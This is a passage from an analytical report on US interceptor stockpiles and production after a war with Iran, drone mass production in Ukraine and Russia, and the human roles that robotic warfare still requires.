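Small changes in budget documents can greatly alter estimates made this way. In spring Cancian and Park put the prewar THAAD stock at about 360, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). By July they had raised the estimate to 452. The likely reason is a change in the budget documents, described in their *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Older documents had shown no THAAD deliveries to American forces until April 2027, but newer ones showed that missiles were already arriving.

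The Patriot figure is also disputed. In August the New York Times cited two sources who said that the United States had fewer than 1,700 left, according to Mamrov (2026) on the Russian news site Vesti. That is about twice the CSIS figure. But the newspaper also wrote of replacing more than 1,500 missiles, close to the drop that CSIS estimates, so the two accounts differ mainly over how many Patriots the United States had before the war. Counting the 400 older missiles would close less than half of the gap.

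Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its combined stock of Patriot, THAAD and two types of naval interceptor since June 2025, when it helped defend Israel in an earlier war with Iran. The CBO compared reported use with the number of missiles the Pentagon had ever bought. It calls the estimate very uncertain, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

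### The administration's denial

President Trump wrote in August that the country had "massive amounts" of munitions and suggested that talk of shortages might be "treasonous" (Liebergen, *Trump pushes back on reports of munitions shortages*, 2026). But in July Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked the Senate for nearly $90 billion in emergency funding and warned of "critical shortfalls" without it (The National, *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal*, 2026). Two months before the war, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned that Patriot and THAAD stocks would stay low until 2030 (Antena 3, *Fostul șef al Armatei SUA, demis de Pentagon, a avertizat*, citing CBS News).

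The White House and its critics disagree partly because they have different wars in mind. The White House says that stocks are large enough for the president's goals. Cancian and Park worry about a later war with China, but they agree that the United States could keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario, because Iranian fire dropped sharply after the first days and American aircraft could switch to cheap guided bombs.

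The shortage may have narrowed Trump's choices even against Iran. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026), the New York Times reported on 25 July that he had shelved plans to escalate partly because interceptor stocks were low. Analysts told ABC News (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026) that he could still have escalated to a full-scale war, so the Times report shows at most that low stocks made escalation less attractive.

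The argument was still going in December, when the New York Times reported that American forces were running low on the air-to-air missiles they use against Iranian drones. The Pentagon's spokesman called most of the report inaccurate but would not discuss details, according to *White House dismisses NYT report of weapons shortages*, from the Russian state news agency TASS.

### Days of supply for the Patriot

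The formula for days of supply shows how little new production could have helped in the first campaign. On the CSIS figures, the Patriot stock fell by 1,300 in 39 days, or about 33.3 a day. Lockheed Martin builds about 650 of the newest model a year, and the United States receives half of them, or 0.9 a day. American forces must therefore have fired about 34.2 a day:

days of supply = 2,330 / (34.2 − 0.9) ≈ 70

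With no new missiles, the stock would have lasted 68 days. Lockheed plans to build 2,000 a year by 2030. If it had already reached that rate and every missile had gone to American forces, the stock would have lasted 81 days. A doubled prewar stock would have lasted 140 days.

Most of the firing came early. By CSIS's count, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. A week into the war, its drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its ballistic missile launches by 90 percent. According to Defense One (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimates that American and allied forces fired about 1,738 surface-to-air missiles in those four days, nearly three for each of the 622 ballistic and cruise missiles they were defending against. The peak was too short for any factory to respond in time.

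Factory output would have mattered much more after the ceasefire. Between early April and late July the Patriot stock fell by another 200 to 270, or about two a day, which means American forces fired about three a day, allowing for deliveries. A factory delivering 2,000 a year to them would have supplied 5.5 a day, enough to refill the stock while the fighting went on.

The formula is also too generous because it treats the stock as one pool. Warships cannot reload their missile tubes at sea, so a destroyer that has fired its interceptors must return to port even if depots at home are full. THAAD missiles need a radar, and Iran destroyed one of the only 13 that the United States has received.

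The same arithmetic explains why forecasts of the recovery differ so much. Replacing 1,500 Patriots would take 4.6 years if the United States continued to receive half of current output, 2.3 years if it received all of it, and nine months if it received 2,000 a year. The New York Times gave a figure of more than two years, IISS three or more, and the CBO at least five for the four types of interceptor it considered.

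If the United States kept every Patriot that Lockheed builds, none would be left for the other 18 countries that use the system. Ukraine has neither a stockpile nor a factory of its own. President Zelensky says it needs about 150 Patriots a month to stop Russian ballistic missiles, which would be 1,800 a year, nearly three times what Lockheed now builds for all its customers. The United States delivered an average of 12 a month in 2026, according to a Fakti.bg summary of reports in The Daily Telegraph and elsewhere. A Ukrainian official said that Ukraine had ten left on 7 October.

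### Why a new missile takes about four years

The American government had been buying about 225 Patriot missiles a year for a decade. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Army requested more than ten times as many, 2,798 according to The National or 3,203 by Cancian and Park's count. Cancian and Park expect the first of these to arrive in May 2029.

Most of the wait comes before the first delivery. Once Congress provides the money, officials may need six months to sign a contract. The first missile arrives about three years later, and the factory takes up to another year to finish the order. CSIS puts the whole process at about 52 months. The time from contract to first delivery used to be about two years, and CSIS attributes the increase to orders that have outgrown capacity. Extra capacity could therefore cut perhaps a year from the wait, but the first missile would still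 arrive about two years after the contract.

Part of those two years goes to getting components, because a late seeker or rocket motor delays the whole missile. The maker can seldom order from someone else, since nearly all critical parts from lower-level suppliers have a single source, as Loidolt notes. A new supplier must first pass government tests, which take up range time and use up missiles. The Pentagon's inspector general also found shortages of rocket motors, explosives, propellants and skilled workers, according to *Iran war has cost on average $246 million per day*, an American news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

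Factory space seems to matter less for the Patriot. Cancian and Park report that Lockheed could already build 2,000 missiles a year with the existing tools and buildings if it ran several shifts, but would have to hire more people and clear up shortages among its suppliers. Robots could work the extra shifts. They would help with seekers or motors only if the suppliers of those parts automated too, and they would not help without orders to fill.

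Small orders explain much of the low output. American forces bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year over the past decade, and Raytheon now makes fewer than 200 a year, although it aims for more than 1,000. American forces fired about 1,100 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles at Iran, but the Air Force bought nearly 500 a year, so Cancian and Park expect new deliveries to replace them within a year. They expect replacing the Patriot missiles to take at least three years. The comparison supports Loidolt's argument that steady peacetime orders matter more than money spent in a crisis.

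The Trump administration has tried to reassure firms with long-term agreements that set capacity targets, and in July it signed a record $58.6 billion contract with Lockheed, according to bne IntelliNews' *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more* (2026). The Pentagon could owe more than $10 billion in penalties if Congress does not fund the missile purchases, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Penalties that large suggest that the firms did not want to risk expanding on promises alone.

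In August Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg gave arms makers 21 days to propose faster deliveries or higher output. The Pentagon said their answers would inform the budget for fiscal year 2028. If CSIS's 52-month figure still applied, the last missile bought with that money would arrive in early 2032. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 defence budget, and CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* finds the proposed increase necessary but insufficient. Tom Karako, who leads CSIS's missile defence work, told Defense One that the Pentagon had set its January production goals before the war used up, in some cases, a decade's worth of output.

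### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

A defender who shoots down cheap drones with costly missiles can lose money on every success. The exchange ratio measures the loss:

exchange ratio = (interceptors fired per drone × price of an interceptor) / price of the drone

The American LUCAS drone, a copy of Iran's Shahed, costs about $35,000. A defender who fires one missile at each such drone spends about 13 times the drone's price with a Sidewinder air-to-air missile ($447,000), 29 times with the larger AMRAAM ($1.03 million), and 114 times with a Patriot ($4 million).

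CSIS found that American forces seldom fired Patriots at cheap drones, although Gulf states may have done so in the first days of the war. Helicopters and fighters shot down many drones with guns or air-to-air missiles. The United States also had laser-guided rockets and small interceptor drones for this purpose, but not enough of them.

The ratio of interceptor price to drone price leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. The CBO prices a THAAD radar at roughly $500 million, so even a Patriot interceptor would be worth its price if it saved one. A defender is more likely to run out of interceptors than of money. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in four days, and firing one Patriot at each would have used three years of Lockheed's current output.

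Defending many places at once is also expensive. In *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that equipment to protect 100 sites against small drones would cost about $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year to run. The cost rises in proportion to the number of sites, while an attacker can choose which of them to swarm. The claim that production capacity decides military strength fits drone defense better than it fits the Patriot. Both sides would use simple machines in large numbers, and a defender that could build interceptor drones as cheaply as the enemy built attack drones would bring the cost ratio close to one.

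### A war over Taiwan

China has thousands of ballistic and cruise missiles, so a war with it would drain American stocks faster than the Iran war did. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2024 that the United States could largely exhaust its munitions within three to four weeks of such a war, and some anti-ship missiles within days, according to The Pulse of NH's *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation*. Heritage estimates that the Pentagon holds less than 10 percent of the interceptors it would need for a long, intense war with China, though that figure depends heavily on the length and intensity Heritage assumes.

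For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Cancian and two colleagues ran 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026, changing assumptions such as how quickly the United States joined the war. American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in about three weeks, most of them JASSMs, and used up their roughly 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. The United States had about 4,400 JASSMs at the start of 2026, according to estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*, and used a quarter of them in the war with Iran.

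China's invasion still failed in most of the games, though both sides lost many ships and aircraft. Running out of one important missile did not decide the result, because American forces had others that were less suitable but still useful. The games covered only the first weeks of fighting, so they could not test what factories would contribute to a longer war. Their results also depend on hit rates that the designers had to estimate.

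Cancian and Park add that China may hold back because its forces lack recent combat experience, while American forces have just shown great skill. That may give the United States time to rebuild its stocks, but nobody can measure how much this difference matters to Chinese leaders.

### How much to store and how much to build

With 2,330 Patriots in stock and 325 new ones a year, most of the missiles fired in any war shorter than about seven years would come from the stockpile. If Lockheed built 2,000 a year and all of them went to American forces, this would be true only of wars shorter than 14 months.

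The case for production capacity is strongest if a war over Taiwan lasts more than a month, as in Smith's scenario. The advantage would then go to the country that could make adequate weapons quickly, and simple strike drones would suit this much better than interceptors that arrive four years after they are ordered. A government that had prepared only for a short war would be at a serious disadvantage.

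Planning for both a full stockpile and the ability to surge production is hard because a factory has little work once the stockpile is full. If missiles last 20 years, a country that wants to keep 5,000 has to replace only 250 a year. A factory able to build 2,000 a year would fill the stockpile from its present level in about two years and then use an eighth of its capacity, unless allies bought the rest. Its owner would be tempted to lay off workers and drop suppliers, and the country would lose the surge capacity it had just paid for.

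An automated line would have no crew to lay off, but it would still need parts when a war came. Seekers and rocket motors take longest to obtain. The United States could store them, as Iran stored missile parts, and have robots assemble them in the first months of a war. Motors age in storage, as missiles do, and stored seekers may become outdated, so the government would have to keep buying replacements for both.

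## Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia use up small drones about as fast as they can build them, so their war tests production capacity more directly than the Iran war did. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Both armies also fire long-range one-way drones, of which Russia's Shaheds are the best known, and Ukraine builds interceptors that chase and destroy other drones.

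### Output by year

Russia publishes little about its output, and most Ukrainian figures come from officials who are also asking allies for money. The sales figures and the 2024 total in the table come from *Game of drones* (2025), a study by OSW, a Warsaw research institute. The FPV figures rest on a statement by Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, who claimed that deliveries in 2025 were almost two and a half times those of 2024 (Hubina, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025).

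| Year | Ukraine, all drones | Ukraine, FPV drones delivered to its forces | Russia, Shahed-type drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sales of 14.1 billion hryvnias | No count | Imports from Iran |
| 2023 | Sales of 23.6 billion hryvnias | No count | Assembly from Iranian kits |
| 2024 | 2.2 million built | About 1.2 million | 6,000 a year planned at Alabuga |
| 2025 | 4 to 5 million built | 3 million | More than 50,000 fired |
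| 2026 | 7 to 10 million, planned or claimed | Contracts by October 54% above all of 2025 | 170 to 190 a day built at Alabuga in August |

Interceptor drones have no column because these totals do not separate them from other types.

Urbanski's commentary for RUSI puts Ukraine's 2025 production at around 4 million "drones and robotic systems", while Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts it at nearly 5 million drones. Neither names a source. Urbanski's figure includes ground robots, so differing definitions do not explain why it is lower. In October 2025, OSW expected a total of more than 4.5 million, including over 2 million FPV drones. Ukrainian forces went on to receive 3 million FPV drones, which makes the higher total somewhat more likely, but the evidence supports only a range of 4 to 5 million.

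Claims for 2026 vary more. A deputy defence minister announced a plan for over 7 million drones (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*). By July, President Zelensky was claiming 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million, in a speech reported in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected 8 to 9 million FPV drones and an even larger number of bombers and interceptors (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Taken literally, his forecast implies a total above 16 million, far more than the president claimed.

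Purchases give a partial check on Firsov's figure. By October the defence ministry's procurement agency had signed contracts for 54 percent more FPV drones than in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). The agency supplied 2.4 million in 2025. If it ordered about that many that year, its 2026 contracts would come to roughly 3.7 million, and other buyers would have to take more than another 3.7 million to reach Firsov's figure. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) covers the same announcement, but its text describes a 3.7-fold rise, which is 270 percent, in deliveries to the ministry, not in production.

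Urbanski's figure of more than 50,000 Shaheds fired at Ukraine in 2025 averages about 137 a day, which is plausible for a year when Alabuga was still growing towards its 2026 rate. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim to have shot down more than 35,000 Shahed-type drones in just under ten months of 2026, or about 120 a day, and some drones always get through. But Russia sends cheap decoys in the same waves, and Urbanski's total may include them.

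Russia's output of smaller drones is much harder to estimate. Ukraine says it shot down nearly 248,000 winged drones and 125,000 copters over the same ten months. These numbers leave out drones that hit their targets, crashed or lost their signal, so they are a minimum for how many Russia used.

### How Ukraine scaled up without large factories

An FPV drone consists mostly of parts that anyone can buy, including a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera and a radio. Assembly takes a workbench and a soldering iron. Early in the full-scale invasion the Ukrainian army had too little money for drones, so volunteers raised funds and many people began building drones in makeshift home workshops. Companies followed, and OSW counted 41 new aircraft makers registered in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Drones account for nearly all of that growth.

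Small makers could build what a particular unit asked for and change it when the unit complained. They were also hard for Russia to bomb. But their drones varied widely. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models, with different assembly methods and uneven quality. The Soviet Union won its production race by making a few plain designs in long runs. Ukraine could not copy that approach because Russian jamming can make a drone's radio useless in weeks, whereas a tank design stayed useful for years.

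In December 2024 the Ukrainian government tried to impose order by requiring makers to certify each drone model. Purchases slowed, and OSW writes that the paperwork created openings for corruption. In June 2025 the defence ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, a website where brigades choose FPV drones from approved suppliers, so makers whose drones fail at the front lose orders. Brigades had received about 200,000 drones through it by December, a small fraction of what the ministry bought centrally.

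Some makers are now large. A British partner of the Ukrainian firm SkyFall says it makes 123,000 drones a month, or one every 23 seconds, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The two figures differ slightly, since one drone every 23 seconds without a break comes to about 113,000 in a 30-day month. At either rate, a single company could build close to half as many FPV drones in a year as the Ukrainian army received in 2025.

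### Alabuga and the Shahed

Russia took a more traditional route with its long-range drones. Workers at the Alabuga plant first assembled kits from Iran and later made the airframes themselves, though the plant still depends on foreign electronics. Journalists have reported that teenage students from a local technical college have worked on the drones, along with young African women, some of whom said recruiters had promised them other jobs. If the plant met its 2024 target of 6,000 drones, its output grew about tenfold in a little over two years, close to the rate at which Soviet tank production grew after 1940.

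A single large plant suits the Shahed better than an FPV drone. The basic Shahed flies a programmed route to a fixed target such as a power station, with no pilot's radio link for an enemy to jam. Its makers can therefore keep one design longer and get better at building it.

### What limited output

In October 2025 Shmyhal said that Ukraine could build 20 million drones in 2026 if its partners helped to pay (Novyny.LIVE, *Ukraine plans to build 20 million drones in 2026*). Ukraine estimated that its defence would need $120 billion that year and hoped to get half from abroad. But funding did not always lead to drone production. In October 2026, €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused. OSW blames slow and secretive procurement for earlier delays.

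Ukrainian makers buy motors, batteries, carbon fibre, cameras and circuit boards from China, which also makes most of the magnets inside the motors. In 2024 China supplied 98 percent of the complete light drones that Ukraine imported, nearly 600,000 of them. In May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped selling drones to Ukraine, but OSW found no sign of this in customs data, because most of the goods arrive through other countries. Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. OSW concludes that a Chinese embargo aimed only at Ukraine would have little effect.

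Russia's small drones use the same Chinese parts as Ukraine's. The two countries' output therefore shows how fast each could assemble drones while China sold to both, but it is much weaker evidence of what either could build alone.

Ukraine supports local parts makers, but China is still a critical supplier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). SkyFall and its British partner, Skycutter, redesigned one drone, the Shrike, to remove every Chinese component for an American competition. This proves it is possible for a batch of thousands, but it doesn't show that millions could be made this way at the same price.

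The supply of explosives limited production of small drones less than production of artillery shells. At a kilogram each, 3 million FPV drones would need about 3,000 tonnes of explosive, which is as much as 300,000 artillery shells contain. American factories would use that amount in three months if they met the Army's target for shell production.

Each FPV drone also needs a trained pilot. But OSW reports that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month in 2025 and needed around 2,500, which suggests that many brigades had a greater shortage of drones than of pilots.

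OSW cites an estimate that jammers stopped up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024. Russia responded with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot and so have no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had tried the idea in 2023 but dropped it in favour of software that steers a drone for its last few hundred metres. Russia began using fibre-optic drones in the summer of 2024 and had them in large numbers by early 2025, while Ukrainian units received their first ones only in April 2025. About 90 percent of the fibre on the market comes from China, so the design added another dependency on China.

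Frequent redesign makes stockpiles less valuable relative to factories. A Patriot interceptor stays useful for about 20 years, but much of a stockpile of radio-controlled drones from 2023 would probably have been useless against the jammers of 2025. Storing parts would help somewhat, because motors go out of date more slowly than radios.

### The American attempt to copy the scale

In summer 2025 Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to give every squad small one-way attack drones by the end of September 2026. The Department of War says the resulting Drone Dominance Program has $1 billion to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027, but the programme's director told the Senate that the deadline was January 2028 (West 2026). Soldiers fly the drones in trials called Gauntlets, and the manufacturers whose drones perform best get orders.

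The War Department first planned for the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders rose from 30,000 to 150,000 per round, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). Cumulative orders would grow about tenfold over the four rounds, so the plan assumed that the price would fall by about 21 percent each time cumulative orders doubled. The Marine Corps has already bought about 8,000 FPV drones at roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

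Deliveries have lagged behind schedule. Urbanski's count of fewer than 3,000 fits the Pentagon's public order tracker in early June, when Neros had shipped 2,400 drones and all the other firms together 560, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). By 25 August the total had reached 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, or 60 percent. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that only three of the 11 firms had finished, although the contracts allowed four and a half months. Some drones were still awaiting inspection. The Pentagon says it ordered 30,000 in this round, about 7,700 more than its tracker listed in August.

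Roblin thinks the most likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips that comply with the legal ban on Chinese components. The programme's designers expected this shortage and wanted large orders to persuade firms to make the missing parts. There are early signs that quality is improving. In September all 11 models in the long-range trial flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first competition had flown ten. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners.

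The American programme remains far smaller than Ukraine's. Ukrainian forces received about 8,200 FPV drones a day in 2025. At that rate, American deliveries up to late August would have covered less than two days, and the full 200,000 would have covered about 24. Ukraine built its industry with Chinese parts and under daily attack, so the American programme is a better guide to how quickly a country can replace a foreign supply chain in peacetime.

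### Whether numbers moved the front line

There is strong evidence that drones changed the fighting. OSW describes a zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep in which drones attack anything that moves, and UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that it was up to 30 kilometres wide by late 2026. Both armies have pulled tanks and guns back from the front. Firsov says that Russian assault groups, which once numbered dozens of soldiers, now often consist of only a few. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that around a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres that previously needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. This substitution of drones for soldiers is close to what advocates of the factory claim predict for an army short of recruits.

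It is less clear that each additional drone added much. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that almost 820,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 killed or seriously wounded more than 240,000 Russians, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). By early December 2026, it had claimed more than 2 million targets hit and 320,000 casualties for that year. Claimed hits had risen about 2.4-fold, but claimed casualties by only a third. Smaller assault groups would explain some of this, since each hit would catch fewer people. The ministry may also have counted targets in 2026 that it left out the year before, and outsiders cannot easily verify either year's figures.

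Russia's advances also weaken the case that production numbers decide military strength. OSW considers fibre-optic drones one of the main reasons that Russia drove Ukrainian forces out of its Kursk region in early 2025, and says the units that flew them played a significant role in later Russian gains in Donetsk. The better design gave Russia an advantage in these areas that Ukraine's rising drone output did not cancel. OSW also stresses that minefields, fortifications, artillery and anti-tank missiles did much to prevent breakthroughs, and it expects drones to remain a supplement to them.

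Mass production of drones has probably helped Ukraine hold its line with fewer soldiers, and has increased the losses both sides suffer when they take ground. It has not given either side a way to break through. Because Russia also builds drones in very large numbers, the war cannot show what would happen to an army whose enemy could build ten times as many.

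## Jobs that an automated military would still need people to do

Since late 2024, Ukraine has captured several Russian positions using remotely controlled machines, with no infantry in the assault. The claim that arms production capacity would decide military strength assumes that machines will do most of the fighting. These operations show how far that has happened and how many people were needed to carry them out.

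### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified position near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with aerial drones and small wheeled or tracked ground robots. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, and they launched about 30 machines, each with its own operator, according to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). 404 Media reports that The Wall Street Journal counted 50 aerial drones. By these counts, there were about two or three people per machine. The soldiers rehearsed three times for an attack that lasted an hour or two. Mud stopped two robots, but Russian fire destroyed none, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*. Infantry then occupied the position and still held it two months later.

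In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade sent four ground robots, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives, against a bunker that its infantry had twice failed to take. The first blew up the entrance, the second stopped outside, and the remaining Russians put up a written notice that they were surrendering (TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots* gives the brigade's account). Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered after the surrender. President Zelensky was probably describing this operation in April 2026, when he announced the first capture of a position by unmanned machines alone. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) called the announcement mainly a publicity move, and one thought the position was small and secondary.

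Machines have also held ground. In 2025 a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, defended a road junction for 45 days. Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away and fired when aerial drones reported movement, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Every two days the robot went back to a crew 4 kilometres behind the line for maintenance. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries (Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026)). Maintenance alone therefore kept the robot away for about 4 to 8 percent of the time.

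The commander of a Ukrainian robot machine gunner says it replaced three to six soldiers, according to Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*. But its operator, drone pilots and maintenance crew may have numbered as many, so the robot probably saved lives without saving much labour. Russian troops also never realised they were fighting a machine, an advantage later robots are less likely to have. The unit raises part of its money through crowdfunding, which gives its commanders some reason to advertise such successes.

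The largest attempt appears to have failed. In late October 2026, Ukraine sent 28 ground robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives, towards Russian lines in the Lyman sector. Russian channels say FPV drones and drone-dropped munitions stopped the attack. The war correspondent David Axe treats the attack as confirmed, but Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) says the number of robots and the outcome are unconfirmed. Axe expects Ukraine can try again, because each robot costs only tens of thousands of dollars. He also points to Operation Vivaldi, in which robots cleared mines and heavy drones dropped armed robots behind Russian positions. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps claims to have retaken 277 square kilometres in that operation, which suggests that robots do better as part of a larger force than in a daylight advance on their own.

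### How many people work behind each machine

Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that researchers studying Ukraine's drones should pay more attention to the people who operate them. A pilot often works with a navigator, who watches video from a reconnaissance drone and talks the pilot towards targets the pilot may never see, as the drone maker RSI Europe explains. The reconnaissance drone needs its own crew. In workshops, technicians update software to extend a drone's range and make it harder to detect, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

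About 80,000 people work in Ukraine's drone operations, and an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 of them fly drones in combat, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. That leaves one to just over two other people for each pilot. The total may not include drivers and cooks who also serve other troops.

Large aircraft need far more staff. A guest commentary for RUSI estimates that older types of drone can each require up to 150 to 200 people for sustained operations, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, which studies large American drones, treats cutting these staffing requirements as an important part of stopping the American force from shrinking even as its budget grows.

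Crewless ships move much of the maintenance work ashore. Sailors can replace a leaking seal or a blocked filter during a voyage, but a ship without a crew must carry duplicate equipment, return to port or meet a repair team at sea. A small boat that explodes on its target avoids this problem because it makes only one trip.

The people who operate the machines are also targets. In one month of 2026, Ukrainian fibre-optic drones struck about 4,200 Russian pilot positions, according to RazomUA's *Russia is expanding its drone force to 101,000 personnel*. An operator usually survives the loss of a robot, but an army can still reduce the number of machines its enemy can use by attacking their operators.

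It is unclear whether Ukraine is shorter of drones or of people to fly them. OSW reports that brigades needed far more drones than they received in 2025. But Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate branch for drone warfare, says his branch has "drones waiting for pilots, not the other way around" (Rarog's *15,000 new vacancies in the Unmanned Systems Forces*). Brovdi was recruiting at the time, and his branch may be better supplied than ordinary brigades.

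### Repair, resupply and explosives

Repair still depends on people. Technicians in the Khartiia brigade solder damaged parts, rebuild frames and change the radio software, and the brigade modifies its robots after nearly every mission. A factory robot can repeat one repair on identical machines, but battle damage varies from robot to robot. An army could avoid some repairs by discarding damaged robots, but factories would then have to build the replacements.

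Robots have taken over resupply faster than any other job. Ukraine's ground robots moved well beyond trials in 2026, when their missions rose from about 7,300 a month in the first quarter to more than 25,000 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska estimates that they perform 80 percent of front-line logistics tasks. Robots also reduce what an army has to carry, because they need no food, water or timber for shelters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, though they do need batteries.

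But people still have to load the robots, and most robots still need a driver at a screen. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, had said that Ukraine would receive 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026. If they all arrived, the missions in August averaged about one per robot delivered, so many robots must have been lost by then or stood idle. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in June that supply problems kept their use below what the front needed, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026).

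Handling explosives requires manual work more than judgement. Robots already lay and clear mines, and machines could fit standard charges to standard drones. Small units that keep changing their drones and warheads will probably still fit them by hand.

### Holding ground and dealing with civilians

Both the Lyptsi attack and the July 2025 surrender ended with infantry entering the position. Robert Tollast of RUSI thinks ground robots, like tanks, would struggle to hold territory without infantry (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026, *'Robots don't bleed'*, CNN).

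RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) gives technical reasons for expecting robots mainly to support infantry for the foreseeable future. Wheeled and tracked robots cannot cross much of the ground that a soldier can climb or wade through. Jamming, weather and hills can interrupt a radio link, while a fibre-optic cable limits a robot's range and can snap. A robot that drove itself would need no link, but it would have to carry much more computing power, making it more expensive.

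Better legs and software could remove many of these obstacles. The 45-day defence shows that a robot can guard a small position if all it has to do is see and shoot. But searching a cellar, treating a wounded prisoner or finding out who lives in a house takes hands and judgement. Kryzhanivska points out that Ukrainian forces operate among children and elderly people, and considers it very dangerous to let ground robots decide whom to kill. An operator could speak to residents through a robot, but each conversation would still take the operator's time.

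### Who decides to fire

A person has to approve each strike only if governments and commanders require it. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the unit behind the 45-day defence, wants a person to make every final decision because software may mistake a friend for an enemy. But Vision of Humanity describes Ukrainian drones that can continue an attack after losing their link, and Russian V2U munitions that identify targets without an operator.

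Legal responsibility is another reason to keep people involved, because a court can punish a commander for an unlawful order but cannot punish a robot. If a person must approve each target, the number of people required depends on how carefully they check. In Gaza, Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system recommended. At that speed one person could approve 180 targets an hour, and requiring human approval would barely limit the size of a force. If each review took ten minutes, one person could approve only six an hour.

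### Why shrinking countries want robots

Ukraine has the most urgent need. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that its front-line units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised number of soldiers, and that in some sectors no more than 12 people hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. About 200,000 soldiers are absent without leave, and analysts estimate the total shortfall at 300,000.

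Russia has a larger population than Ukraine but heavier losses. Zelensky said that Ukraine killed or seriously wounded more than 35,000 Russian soldiers in April 2026, and Brovdi claimed that Russian losses had exceeded reinforcements for five months. But Zelensky also said that the Russian force in Ukraine was still growing, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*. All three claims can be true only if many wounded soldiers return to duty or Russia brings in troops from elsewhere. Russia is expanding its drone force to 101,000 people rather than using drones to shrink its army, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that Russia is creating drone units throughout its armed forces on a "mass army" principle.

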